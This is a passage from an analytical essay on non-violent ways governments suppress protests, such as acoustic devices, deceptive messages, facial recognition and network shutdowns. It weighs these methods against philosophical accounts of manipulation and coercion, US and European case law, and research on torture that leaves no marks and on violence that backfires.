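| Type of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives people reasons to consider | A minister defends the new law on television |
| Incentive | Makes leaving more attractive, while staying remains acceptable | The city offers free trains home until five o'clock |
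| Manipulation | Steers people's decisions without their knowing how | Fake accounts post that everyone is leaving |
| Coercion | Leaves people only one acceptable option | A ministry threatens to sack any employee who stays |
| Incapacitation | Makes protesting impossible, whatever people decide | Barriers close every street into the square |

The table's account of manipulation comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines it as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover by trying to understand what affected their decision. A coerced person knows what is happening and can say afterwards that they had no choice, whereas a manipulated person may believe the decision was entirely their own. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to their autonomy,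 their ability to run their own lives. On that view, manipulation can be harmful even when it does its target no other harm.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be open. People often know when they are being guilt-tripped. Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method gives the other person a good reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* also lists some open tactics, such as nagging, among the things people could reasonably call manipulation. The list also includes drawing attention to something a person fears about an option and heightening that fear.

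The text message in the hypothetical march fits that last description well. Its purpose isn't hidden, so it isn't manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. The text doesn't mention a penalty, but it could still coerce some of its 10,000 recipients and merely annoy others, because what people can accept depends on their circumstances. A foreign student who could lose a visa may feel there is no choice but to leave, while a retired citizen may dismiss the message and stay.

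### Four hard cases

Suppose a scent could make a crowd of protesters content to go home, though nobody has shown that one can. They leave happy, and the next morning they remember a pleasant afternoon. If harm means feeling bad, it is hard to argue that any of them was harmed. But they had come to oppose a law, and they dropped that aim without deciding to.

If the scent contains a drug that acts directly on the body, it resembles the secret vaccination. Douglas says a person trespasses on someone's body by touching them without consent or by significantly altering their body by a route that doesn't pass through their mind. A scent that works through smell and memory, like fresh bread, is a harder case. Douglas describes someone playing the sound of frying onions to a sleeping guest, whose mouth waters. That might be trespass, since using magnets to produce the same effect clearly would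 be. But a rule broad enough to cover the onions may also cover wearing perfume on a date, which most people would find absurd, and Douglas doesn't solve this problem.

Even if the scent isn't a bodily trespass, releasing it secretly is manipulation as Susser and colleagues understand it. A sign announcing a calming scent in the square would largely remove that objection, because people could hold their noses or leave. It wouldn't remove the objection to a drug, because posting a sign doesn't obtain people's consent.

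If the police accurately forecast a downpour at four o'clock and half the crowd goes home, the police have used persuasion. Douglas has a similar example, in which someone warns a neighbour about an escaped lion. The warning makes the neighbour's stress hormones surge, but it doesn't trespass on the neighbour's body. The forecast likewise gives the marchers useful information, and they can decide whether to stay in the rain.

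If the police openly send marchers an accurate forecast of rain, it matters little that they hope people will leave. If they send it from a fake profile in the organisers' name, the forecast may still be accurate, but people will trust it because they are mistaken about who sent it. Klenk's account raises a further doubt about an officer who would have sent the same forecast on a sunny day, since that officer cares only about emptying the square and happens to be telling the truth. The marchers still have a good reason to take an umbrella, so the fault lies more with the officer than in the message's effect on them.

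**A false message that the march is cancelled.** This is the clearest wrong of the four. The government misrepresents an option, which Pettit counts as interference, and people who believe the message lose the chance to march. If one of them had flu and would have stayed in bed anyway, she has lost nothing, but the government has still lied to her about a decision that was hers to make. Her position is close to that of Ripstein's homeowner. Someone who saw through the lie has a weaker complaint, since Susser and colleagues would call this only attempted manipulation.

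Suppose a city fills the square near parliament with ponds and raised flower beds, making it impossible to gather there. For Pettit, this is interference if the planners knew it would prevent protests, because the city has removed an option, even though it acted openly and didn't lie to or threaten anyone. If the city had built the ponds to prevent flooding, without thinking about protests, it would not have interfered, though the practical result would be the same.

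Much also depends on whether people can gather elsewhere. For Pettit, two versions of an act, such as sending a newspaper a letter or an email, count as one option if the difference doesn't matter to the person choosing. A second square beside parliament might be just as good for protesters, but a field on the edge of town would not be. People who grow up after the change may never think of the old square as a place to protest, so they could lose something without missing it.

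### The case for sparing people injury

Defenders of force-free methods have a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the meaning of harm. Almost anyone in the square would rather receive the text message than face the baton charge. If part of the crowd is about to storm parliament, the government has to act, and people whose fingers were broken by batons would get little comfort from knowing that the police had refused to manipulate them.

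States may sometimes disperse a crowd, and a theory of rights has to allow for that. Douglas does so by distinguishing infringing a right from violating it, which means infringing it without sufficient justification. Pettit holds that a state under proper control can restrict people's choices without dominating them, much as natural obstacles do. Police may therefore use a method that infringes a right if they have a good enough reason, and the less the method burdens the protesters, the easier it is to find one.

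There is also a danger in defining rights violations too broadly, because the definition could cover supermarkets that use bakery smells to make customers hungry and politicians who try to influence crowds. A broad idea of harm can even work against protesters. James Edwards discusses Hamish Stewart's example of a society where the thought of other people drinking carrot juice traumatises so many people that a ban might prevent harm. A large march can frighten shopkeepers and residents, and if fear alone counted as harm, a government could cite their fear as a reason to ban the march.

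These are good arguments for preferring a loudspeaker to a baton when police have a valid reason to clear a square, but they don't justify clearing it without one. James Edwards considers a customer who punches a ticket-seller to take a ticket. The customer can't excuse the punch by saying that killing the ticket-seller would have been easier. Similarly, tricking a peaceful crowd into leaving is better than beating it, but a government may have no right to do either. The argument that these methods spare people injury also assumes that the police would otherwise have used force, and the evidence on that is unclear.

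A narrower test makes it easier to answer the worry that every influence on a protest would count. Under this test, an influence needs a justification if officials knowingly use it to shrink the protest and it works by removing or misrepresenting people's options, threatening them, secretly steering their decisions or significantly altering their bodies. The test covers the false cancellation, the secret scent, the threatening text and ponds that planners chose in order to keep protesters out, but not the open rain warning or the minister's television interview. It also covers an honest order to leave with a penalty attached, though the police may well be able to justify such an order.

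The moral case for force-free methods is therefore strongest when they are used openly. People who hear an order can argue with it, ignore it and accept the consequences, or challenge it later. A secret method may prevent the same injuries, but it takes away those choices.

### When a protest never happens

Suppose a false rumour keeps 10,000 people at home, and each loses no more than an afternoon. Pettit and Kolodny agree that domination and inferiority matter only because of what they do to individual people. So on their view, although the movement may seem to have suffered a great loss when no individual has, a large wrong to the movement must consist of wrongs to individual people.

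Suppressing a march of 10,000 people deprives each would-be marcher of the chance to take part in a march of that size, which is a greater loss than a ten-thousandth of the march. Similarly, when a concert hall cancels a performance for 1,000 people, each of them misses the whole concert.

The threshold model makes this question harder, because a government that makes one person in 100 slightly more nervous can keep 98 others at home without doing anything to them directly. The 98 had no right to her company, and nobody would have wronged them if she had stayed home with a cold. But they can complain that the government had no right to deter a willing companion. Their complaint is weaker than hers, but many more people have it.

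People who would never have marched may also lose some protection against the state. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that Pettit's theory relies on citizens to keep the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it, through voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution. A government that can quietly prevent protests has weakened one of the checks on its power over everyone.

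Simpson thinks this theory defeats itself, because people strong enough to resist a government are also strong enough to overpower any individual. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower the slave by acting together. Even if all three are kind, the slave depends on their staying kind, and everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. Pettit could reply that a crowd that hasn't agreed to act together has no single will that anyone could be subject to. But the objection is a good reason not to treat every lost protest as a loss for freedom, since a crowd can also gather to terrorise a minority. It doesn't show that checks on a government are useless, because republicans regard domination as a matter of degree.

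One prevented march probably does little to weaken those checks, so it is hard to argue that preventing it wrongs a citizen who had no interest in going. The case against a regular practice is much stronger. James Edwards reasons similarly about trespass, which he judges by the effects of the rule rather than the effects of one trespasser's nap. Even if each person loses only a few afternoons, when a government routinely and secretly keeps protests from forming, people can no longer take the absence of protest as a sign that the public accepts a law.

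## When the law counts an act as force, seizure or interference

A protester who believes the police wronged her needs a legal claim that covers what they did. Under some claims, a judge first decides whether officers used force on her, restrained her or made her suffer severely. If they did none of these, the police don't have to justify their actions. Under other claims, a public authority has to justify any limit it placed on her freedom to assemble or speak, whatever means it used.

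American and European law each have some rules about what is done to a person and others about limits on rights. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, on seizures, and Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on ill-treatment, are of the first kind. The First Amendment and the Convention's articles on private life, expression and assembly are of the second. The main difference between the two systems is how far a protester who was not restrained or badly hurt can pursue a claim that her rights were limited.

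### The intent to restrain

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures. In 2014 two police officers in Albuquerque, New Mexico, approached Roxanne Torres as she got into her car. She thought they were carjackers and drove off. The officers fired 13 shots and hit her twice in the back, but she escaped and drove 75 miles to a hospital. When she sued, the lower courts held that the officers had not seized her, because she got away.

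In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that police seize someone when they apply physical force to the person's body with intent to restrain, even if the person escapes. The Court drew on old English law, under which an officer who touched a debtor in order to arrest him had made the arrest even if the debtor ran. Police can also seize someone without contact, through a show of authority such as an order to halt, but only if the person obeys.

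Judges infer intent to restrain from what officers visibly do, not from their private thoughts. Force doesn't count as a seizure if it is accidental, or if officers use it deliberately for a purpose other than restraint. This rule helped Torres, but it often weakens protesters' claims, because police who fire tear gas at a crowd usually want people to leave.

The Fourth Amendment limits police force only when there is a seizure. The force must then be objectively reasonable, and judges weigh how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat and whether they were resisting arrest.

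### Why driving people away is seldom a seizure

Federal appeals courts have applied *Torres* to crowds, and each court's rulings bind only its own region. The most detailed reasoning is in *Puente v. City of Phoenix* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states. About 6,000 people protested outside a rally that President Trump held in Phoenix in August 2017. After hours of calm, some protesters threw bottles and tried to push over a fence, and then someone threw a canister of unknown gas at the police. Officers began clearing the area with tear gas and flash-bang grenades at about 8:35 p.m. and first announced that the assembly was unlawful at 8:52.

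Protesters who had thrown nothing sued as a group. The judges were willing to assume that gas, light and sound could amount to physical force, but they found no intent to restrain, which means to detain or confine people, even briefly. The police had tried to make the crowd leave. The judges reasoned that if an order to leave were a seizure, a librarian who sent everyone home at closing time would be seizing every reader who obeyed. It would be a seizure, however, if the librarian grabbed a lingering reader and marched him to the door.

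The library example is persuasive about orders to leave, and it explains why dispersal is not confinement. It is less persuasive about tear gas, because readers have no right to stay in a closed library and the librarian doesn't hurt them. It also doesn't explain why police should need less justification for causing pain to make people move than to make them stop.

The Eighth Circuit, which covers states from North Dakota to Arkansas, had reached a similar result more cautiously in *Dundon v. Kirchmeier* (2023). On a freezing night in November 2016, officers used tear gas, rubber bullets, bean bag rounds and water hoses on people protesting against an oil pipeline near the Standing Rock reservation. The court held that the officers had qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. It reasoned that earlier law had not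 clearly made the officers' actions a seizure, and it did not decide whether they were one.

The Eighth Circuit went further two years later in *Keup v. Sarpy County* (2025). A deputy at a protest in Omaha fired pepper balls, and one hit Adam Keup in the eye and permanently damaged his sight. Keup was standing on the sidewalk and did not know that police had ordered the crowd to leave. The deputy testified that he had aimed at the ground in front of Keup to disperse the crowd, and the judges found no seizure. They also noted that county rules allowed deputies to target individuals only within 30 feet, and that Keup was farther away. On that reasoning, a deputy who hits someone from beyond the permitted range is in a better legal position than one who hits someone within it.

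The Eighth Circuit contrasted this with *Marks*, a 2024 case in which an officer shot a protester with a similar projectile from five to ten feet away. That officer testified that he wanted to restrain the man's movement, so the shot was a seizure. Although judges are supposed to look at conduct rather than private motives, in both cases they relied partly on the officer's own account of his purpose.

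The Eighth Circuit left the question open again in March 2026, in *Hollamon v. Pennington County*. A sergeant fired pepper balls at people climbing a fence around a pipeline site in Minnesota. Two judges assumed that this was a seizure and found the force reasonable. The third, Jane Kelly, would have found no seizure, because officers stood back for about 45 minutes and let people leave. She acknowledged the trial court's concern that this reasoning could create a "legal black hole", in which officers could use any amount of force as long as they wanted the crowd to disperse.

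Dispersing a crowd can sometimes count as a seizure. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cheairs v. City of Seattle* (2025), Taylor Cheairs was filming a protest when an officer threw a blast ball, a grenade that emits light, noise and pepper powder. It bounced off the pavement and exploded against his groin. The judges considered the weapon's design and how the officer had used it. The manufacturer described it as a device for distracting and disorienting people, and it landed between the police and the crowd, which suggested an intent to push people back. But the officer had thrown it overhand towards a crowd, and it could cause serious injury. A jury could reasonably have decided either way on whether this was a seizure.

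Cheairs still lost, because people near him were throwing things at the police and the judges considered the force reasonable. The ruling's comparison with an earlier case, *Sanderlin v. Dwyer* (2024), is more useful to other protesters. In that case, an officer fired a foam projectile at a man holding a sign, and the Ninth Circuit treated the shot as a seizure because the launcher's main purpose was to incapacitate people.

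By these standards, the devices that hurt people least are the hardest to challenge as seizures. Manufacturers design heat beams and piercing tones to make people move away, not to stop them. Police might still seize someone by using a tone so loud that the person collapses, or by aiming a beam at people who have no way out.

### What remains without a seizure

Someone whom police hurt without seizing can invoke the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive people of liberty without due process of law. The Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. But the person must prove that the official's conduct "shocks the conscience", which is much harder than proving it was unreasonable.

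The Ninth Circuit uses two versions of this test. If officials had time to deliberate, deliberate indifference to the resulting harm is enough. If they had to make a snap judgment, they must have intended to harm people for reasons unrelated to legitimate police work. In Phoenix the police decided to clear the area within about three minutes, so the stricter version applied, and the protesters couldn't meet it. They pointed to a souvenir coin, owned by several officers, that mocked a protester hit in the groin by a munition. The judges gave it little weight because it was made after the event.

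Officials would have more time to think before a network shutdown or a planned use of a sound device, so protesters might have to prove only deliberate indifference. They would still need to show harm serious enough for a judge to find shocking.

### Edrei v. Maguire: sound as force

The most important American ruling on an acoustic device is *Edrei v. Maguire* (2018), from the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The case arose from the December 2014 protest at which New York police repeatedly sounded a deterrent tone at close range. People had gathered near Madison Avenue and 57th Street to watch and film officers making arrests, and police used the tone along with orders to move onto the sidewalk. Six of the people there sued over their injuries.

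Two officers, including Lieutenant John Maguire, asked the courts to dismiss the case before trial. They argued that sound isn't force and that no earlier ruling had established that it was. At that stage judges must accept the plaintiffs' version of events, though the judges in this case also had video from the scene.

The court rejected both arguments. Although using sound as force was new, the pain and incapacitation it caused were not, and officers didn't need a ruling about this device to know that they mustn't inflict them without good reason. The judges compared the device to stun grenades, which also work through noise.

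The protesters had not claimed that the police seized them, so the court applied the Fourteenth Amendment. Its test, which came from a Supreme Court case about a man in jail, was milder than the one in Phoenix. Judges compare the need for force with the amount used, and consider the injuries, the threat, any resistance and any effort by officers to limit the force. At worst, these protesters had been blocking traffic. The court held that officers would violate the Constitution if, to move nonviolent people to the sidewalk, they purposely used the device in a way that could cause serious injury.

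That holding depends on the capacity for serious injury. The court did not forbid police to own acoustic devices or to broadcast messages with them, as officers did in Phoenix in 2017 and in Portland in 2025. It also did not decide whether a tone that causes only pain needs the same justification. A burst that makes people a hundred metres away cover their ears may be too weak to count as force, even if it clears the street as effectively as a more dangerous one.

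The Supreme Court declined to hear the officers' appeal in 2019. The 2021 settlement, under which New York police gave up the tone, ended the case without a trial, so no jury decided what the device had done to the people who sued. The ruling does not bind other appeals courts. The Ninth Circuit cited it in the Phoenix case to support treating sound as physical force, although it described it as a Fourth Amendment ruling.

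In November 2026 the law in the western states moved further from New York's. In *REACH Community Development v. USDHS* (2026), the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to lift a temporary ban on tear gas near an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) building in Portland, Oregon. Federal agents had repeatedly used the gas against protesters there, and the case concerned people who lived across the street. OPB's *Appeals court panel overturns pause on chemical munitions use near Portland ICE facility* (2026) reported that the gas had seeped into homes and that some residents had worn gas masks to sleep.

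The majority held that the residents had to show both that the government's conduct shocked the conscience and that it violated a right "deeply rooted" in American history. It found no historical right to be free from non-lethal crowd-control devices during disruptive demonstrations. Judge Ana de Alba, who dissented, would have asked only whether the conduct shocked the conscience.

A historical test makes new technology especially hard to challenge, since 18th-century lawmakers could not have considered a millimetre-wave beam. The outcome also depends on whether judges describe the right as protection from crowd-control devices, which has little history, or from unjustified injury by officials, which has long been prohibited. The ruling covers responses to disruptive demonstrations, so it may not settle cases where police use a device on an orderly one. Even so, someone whose hearing was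 damaged by the same tone would probably have a much better claim in New York than in Portland.

### How far the First Amendment fills the gap

The First Amendment can protect protesters even when police never touch them. In the western states, police may break up a protest only if there are objective grounds to see a "clear and present danger" of riot, disorder, blocked traffic or another immediate threat to public safety. If 10,000 people stand peacefully in a square and block nothing, driving them out with a painful tone should violate the First Amendment even though it isn't a seizure.

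This protection is weak because most large marches block traffic. The UN Human Rights Committee generally expects police to tolerate a peaceful crowd unless the disruption is serious and sustained. The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment does not always require police to give a spoken order before clearing a crowd.

Protesters can also sue for retaliation. They must show that they were doing something the First Amendment protects, that the official's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial reason for the response. They don't have to show force or injury. Threatening someone or putting them on a watchlist for attending a march could be enough.

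Plaintiffs who claim retaliation have difficulty proving the officer's motive. Keup lost his retaliation claim as well, because he had been standing still with camera equipment in a backpack and nothing showed that the deputy had targeted him for expressing a view. Cheairs had no evidence that the officer knew he was filming. Sanderlin had a better case, since the officer could see his protest sign and warned him before firing.

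The pattern of events can be evidence of retaliation, as in the Ninth Circuit's *LA Press Club v. Noem* (2026), which arose from protests against immigration raids in southern California. Federal officers had hit journalists and legal observers who stood far from any trouble, and had fired on people who were already leaving. The judges accepted that this was strong circumstantial evidence of retaliation. They also held that frightening people out of speaking is itself an injury, which allowed the plaintiffs to sue. But they found the trial court's order against the officers too broad, and Judge Hernan Vera's *Order Granting Revised Preliminary Injunction* (2026) replaced it in July.

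The protesters in the Ninth Circuit's *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026) were less successful. The lead plaintiff, Jack Dickinson, protested outside the Portland ICE building. He, two other protesters and two journalists had been near crowds when federal agents used tear gas or pepper balls. A trial judge barred agents from using them unless someone posed an imminent threat of physical harm. On 10 November 2026, the same day as the ruling on the neighbours, the appeals court lifted that order. It held that agents may use non-lethal force "to clear crowds and restore order" without waiting for such a threat.

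The Ninth Circuit had explained its reasoning on motive more fully in an April order in the case. There had been at least 150 protests at the building, and at some of them people threw bricks, blocked the driveway or attacked officers. The court thought it more likely that the five were caught up in efforts to restore order than that agents targeted them for their views. It added that even excessive force doesn't prove hostility to speech. Because the five had sued the president and the department rather than individual agents, they also needed to show a policy or pattern of retaliation. Both Portland lawsuits can continue, OPB reported, but without temporary limits on the weapons.

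Retaliation law therefore helps most when officials single people out. The text message in the hypothetical march is a good candidate for a retaliation claim because it states that recipients were contacted for taking part in the gathering. A network shutdown, however, affects protesters, shoppers and commuters, and an official can always say that the aim was public order. In August 2011 BART, the San Francisco area's train operator, cut mobile service in some of its stations to stop a protest over a police shooting. The shutdown led to complaints and a new policy, but no court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

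In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment bars government officials from coercing private businesses into punishing speech the officials dislike. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it. A protester whose bank or phone company dropped her after similar pressure from an official could make the same argument.

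Surveillance fits American law least well. The Fourth Amendment covers searches as well as seizures, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of someone's phone location records. But in 1973, long before police used facial recognition, the Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be "a mystery to the world". Police who use facial recognition cameras to identify everyone on a march may therefore not be conducting a search under the Fourth Amendment.

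### Interference without injury

Under human rights law, a judge would first ask whether there was an interference, meaning any act by the state that limits a right. If there was, the state has to justify it under the four-part test, whether or not it used force. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 37 also has rules for particular methods. States that gather information about protesters need a published legal framework that courts can scrutinise. Police who film a demonstration need public guidelines to ensure that the cameras don't deter people from attending. The ban on blocking internet access also covers measures against one technology, such as a single messaging app. States should also make sure that internet companies don't unduly restrict assemblies.

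The Committee's rules on dispersal concern the decision to end an assembly, so they apply equally whether police use a baton charge or a loudspeaker. Americans can't easily rely on these rules in their own courts because the United States, though it has ratified the Covenant, declared that the main articles do not by themselves give people claims there.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) applied similar principles under the European Convention. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin within days and arrested him in a metro station. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then under €300, for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration with a "quickly assembled" object.

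Glukhin said that police must have used facial recognition, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the metro. Russia did not clearly admit this, but it gave no other explanation for how officers had found him so fast, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account. Although nobody had injured him, the Court found violations of his rights to freedom of expression, private life and a fair trial.

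The Court reasoned that facial recognition is highly intrusive, and that using it live to locate and arrest someone requires the strongest justification. Glukhin's offence was minor, and he had endangered no one. It also warned that using the technology against peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly.

Because police arrested and fined Glukhin, his case doesn't show how the court would treat identification alone. Two other rulings come closer to that question. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court found that British police had violated the privacy of John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no criminal record, by keeping notes on his attendance at demonstrations in an extremism database. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal ruled on Ed Bridges's challenge to the cameras outside the Cardiff arms fair. It held that scanning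 his face interfered with his private life, even though he was on no watchlist and the police deleted his data almost at once. The court found the scanning unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, has applied the same approach to a network shutdown. In 2020 it ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting off the internet during protests in September 2017, since Togo could point to no law that allowed it. The court didn't need to find that the shutdown had physically hurt anyone.

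### Can pain or fear without marks be ill-treatment?

The European Convention also has a threshold based on suffering. Article 3 bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, whatever the justification. Partly for that reason, the European Court applies it only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. The Court considers how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects, and in some cases the victim's sex, age and health.

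Treatment can be inhuman or degrading without causing lasting physical injury. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the Court found that five British interrogation techniques, including continuous loud noise, amounted together to inhuman and degrading treatment. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), police threatened a kidnapping suspect with severe pain to make him reveal where a missing child was. The Court held that the threat was inhuman treatment even though police never carried it out. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), police slapped two brothers once each, and the Court held that this was degrading even if it caused no serious or lasting suffering.

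All these people were under police control. The Court has been less ready to find ill-treatment in a public square, where people can usually walk away. *Oya Ataman v. Turkey* (2006) concerned a protest by 40 or 50 people in Istanbul, which police broke up with pepper spray. Oya Ataman, a lawyer who had helped to organise it, had no medical evidence of harmful effects, so her claim of ill-treatment failed. Even without that evidence, the Court found that the dispersal violated her freedom of assembly, because the protesters had posed no danger beyond some disruption to traffic.

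A brief tone that makes people wince would therefore probably not be ill-treatment. The argument for ill-treatment would be stronger for someone trapped at the front of a dense crowd, or for a terrified child who couldn't get away. An unsigned text saying that the authorities know who someone is would usually fall well short of ill-treatment, but a credible threat of torture would not. In a temporary order to Serbia in 2025, the Court also treated sound devices as a possible danger to crowds, but it did not decide whether police had used one.

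### Where the quieter methods fall

The table compares how these rules would probably treat each method if police used it to break up a peaceful march.

| Method | Claims about force, restraint or suffering | Claims about a limited right |
|---|---|---|
| Painful tone or heat beam | Rarely a seizure; strongest in New York if serious injury was possible | Covered in both systems, as a dispersal |
| Facial recognition | Not covered | Covered by human rights law; in the US, mainly if police retaliate |
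| Threatening text | Not covered unless the threat is extreme | Covered by human rights law; in the US, a possible retaliation claim |
| Network shutdown | Not covered | Covered by human rights law; uncertain in the US |
| False message that the march is off | Not covered | Probably covered, but largely untested |
| Calming drug in the air | Possibly force; a seizure if it incapacitates people | Covered by the right to private life in Europe |
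| Calming light or music | Not covered | Doubtful |

The European entry for a drug rests on *Storck v. Germany* (2005), in which the European Court held that even a minor interference with someone's body against their will engages the right to private life. A scent or a coloured lamp doesn't clearly interfere with the body, and people remain free to stay and protest, so it is harder to identify a limit that the government would have to justify. A government that floods a hashtag with cheerful posts could also argue that it is only speaking, as governments are allowed to do.

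Even when a method clearly burdens protesters, their lawyers have to find a right that covers it. When Canadians had their bank accounts frozen, the right against unreasonable seizure did not cover the freeze itself.

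## Why suppression without injury is hard to see and prove

Even when a government violates a protester's rights, the protester still needs evidence that the government did it. A beam of sound or a few thousand fake posts may leave a protester with nothing to show a judge. Some governments may choose such methods partly for this reason. The best-known evidence that officials think this way comes from research on torture.

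### Torture that leaves no marks

In *Torture and Democracy*, a talk about his book of the same title, the political scientist Darius Rejali (2008) argues that outside scrutiny changed how torturers work. He separates scarring methods, such as leg clamps, from "clean" methods that leave few marks, such as electric shocks and sleep deprivation. When newspapers and human rights groups in democracies began looking for abuse, police there turned to clean methods. As human rights monitoring spread around the world from the 1960s, many authoritarian states did the same, partly because they could lose foreign aid over a bad record.

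Rejali tried to trace the origin of every torture technique of the past 200 years. By 2008, nobody had recorded the use of leg clamps, which break the legs, for more than 40 years. About nine countries used electric shocks before 1960, and the number then doubled every decade. Interrogators had little practical reason to prefer electricity, since a strong current can kill and a shock can clench the victim's jaw, preventing speech. Where monitoring collapsed, as it did in the former Communist bloc, torturers went back to methods that scar. Rejali also found that slave dealers used methods that left no scars, long before human rights groups existed, because scars lowered the price of a slave.

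In an earlier paper, *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker* (2002), Rejali described how leaving no marks helps the torturer. Officials can deny that anything happened, and the public wonders whether the victim is exaggerating. Victims struggle to convince doctors, lawyers and sometimes their own families. The paper quotes an account of an officer who stopped a beating because scars would bring complaints from Amnesty International.

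Tabak (2008), in a review of *Torture and Democracy*, praises the book's historical data but objects that it lacks statistical analysis. This matters for the figures on electric shocks. Taken literally, they imply that the number of countries using shocks rose from nine in 1960 to 144 by 2000, about three-quarters of the world's states. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, as doctors and campaigners learned to recognise clean torture. Scrutiny is one possible cause of the spread, but the historian Alfred McCoy gives a larger role to the CIA, which studied psychological interrogation during the Cold War and taught it to allied security forces. Neither better detection nor CIA training easily explains why scarring methods returned where monitoring collapsed, though the evidence for that return comes from one group of countries.

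### From cells to streets

Rejali counts as torture only what officials do to people who are detained and helpless. In a cell, the victim's body may be the only evidence, so a torturer has reason to avoid marks. A protester in a square can usually leave, and thousands of others may be filming, so police there have more reason to avoid images.

One of Rejali's own examples shows the difference. In May 1963 Alabama patrol officers jabbed civil rights marchers with electric cattle prods, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page. The weapons writer Rex Applegate said that a battery-powered police version, the Shok Baton, gave a painful shock and was good at moving crowds. But the press compared it to a cattle prod, and American police kept their wooden batons.

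So police gave up a device that left few marks and kept one that breaks bones. This suggests that police under scrutiny choose whatever looks least cruel to an audience. It contradicts a simple version of the thesis, in which they choose whatever leaves the least evidence on the body. A 1967 study that Rejali cites advised that new police devices, even harmless ones, should not antagonise bystanders or appear cruel. A network shutdown easily meets that standard, but an acoustic device does less well because a video can show people clutching their ears.

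Scrutiny can't fully explain why governments use force-free methods, though. Police in democracies still use tear gas and rubber bullets in front of cameras. China and Iran, where journalists have far less freedom to embarrass the police, make heavy use of surveillance and network controls. These methods also cost little per person reached, so they would appeal even to a government that didn't care about its reputation. A better test would compare what police forces buy before and after a scandal over violence at a protest.

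### When violence backfires

Visible violence against protesters can damage a government more than a lawsuit would, because it can backfire by increasing support for their movement. In *Justice Ignited* (2007), the social scientist Brian Martin argues that backfire requires people to regard what happened as unjust and the news to reach enough of them.

Martin's examples include East Timor, which Indonesia then occupied. In November 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on a procession at a cemetery in Dili, and more than 200 people died. Foreign journalists were there, and one, Max Stahl, filmed the attack and had the tapes smuggled out. The massacre greatly increased foreign support for East Timor's independence. Earlier massacres there, with no film and no foreign witnesses, had attracted little attention.

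The political scientist Omar Wasow found a similar pattern in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially those that police or vigilantes attacked, increased news coverage of civil rights and public concern about them. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violence by protesters shifted coverage and concern towards crime and disorder. Police who beat peaceful marchers therefore risk helping the marchers' cause, but may avoid this if they can present the crowd as violent.

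Repression does not reliably backfire. A 2007 review by the political scientist Christian Davenport found studies in which repression increased protest, reduced it or made no clear difference. In an experiment in Zimbabwe, Lauren Young (2019) prompted some opposition supporters to think about things that frightened them, and they became less willing to express dissent. The famous examples also give a biased picture, because people remember them for backfiring. Television viewers around the world saw the Chinese army crush the Tiananmen protests in 1989, but no movement of that size has challenged the government since.

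A method without images or victims may meet neither of Martin's conditions. Newspapers can't print a photograph of someone who stayed at home, and a slow phone connection doesn't look like an injustice. But people can react against force-free methods once they notice them. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found in 2018 that when China suddenly blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users installed software to get around the block, which also gave them access to sites that China had censored for years. The threat of facial recognition probably helped to bring a record crowd to Budapest Pride in 2025. Governments that use quiet methods avoid backfire mainly when people don't notice the methods or don't think them worth fighting.

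### What police have to record

The table compares the FBI's data collection and the English referral rule, which apply mainly to deaths and serious injuries, with rules that do not require an injury.

| System | What triggers a record | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| FBI national use-of-force collection | A death, a serious bodily injury, or a shot at or towards a person | National figures from agencies that choose to take part |
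| Mandatory referral to the police watchdog in England and Wales | A death or serious injury after contact with police, and some serious allegations | Statistics and some investigation findings |
| Metropolitan Police live facial recognition log | Each deployment | Place, watchlist size, alerts and arrests |
| California's law on military equipment | Owning listed equipment, including acoustic devices | An annual summary of how police used it |

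The FBI defines a serious bodily injury as one involving unconsciousness, a substantial risk of death, lasting and obvious disfigurement, or the lasting loss or impairment of a limb, organ or mental faculty. In England and Wales, a serious injury means a fracture, a deep cut or laceration, damage to an internal organ, or the impairment of any bodily function. Police there must refer a case to the watchdog if there is an indication that direct or indirect contact with them may have caused or contributed to such an injury.

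Permanent hearing loss should meet both definitions, but a doctor has to diagnose it first, and someone has to connect it with what the police did, perhaps weeks later. Fear, a missed march or an hour without a phone signal meets neither definition.

The Metropolitan Police's log shows that a force can publish figures on a method that injures nobody. But the log leaves out the names of people on the watchlist, and the force publishes much less about searches officers run later on recorded footage. Some American cities, such as Detroit, publish figures on their facial recognition searches, but no federal law requires them to.

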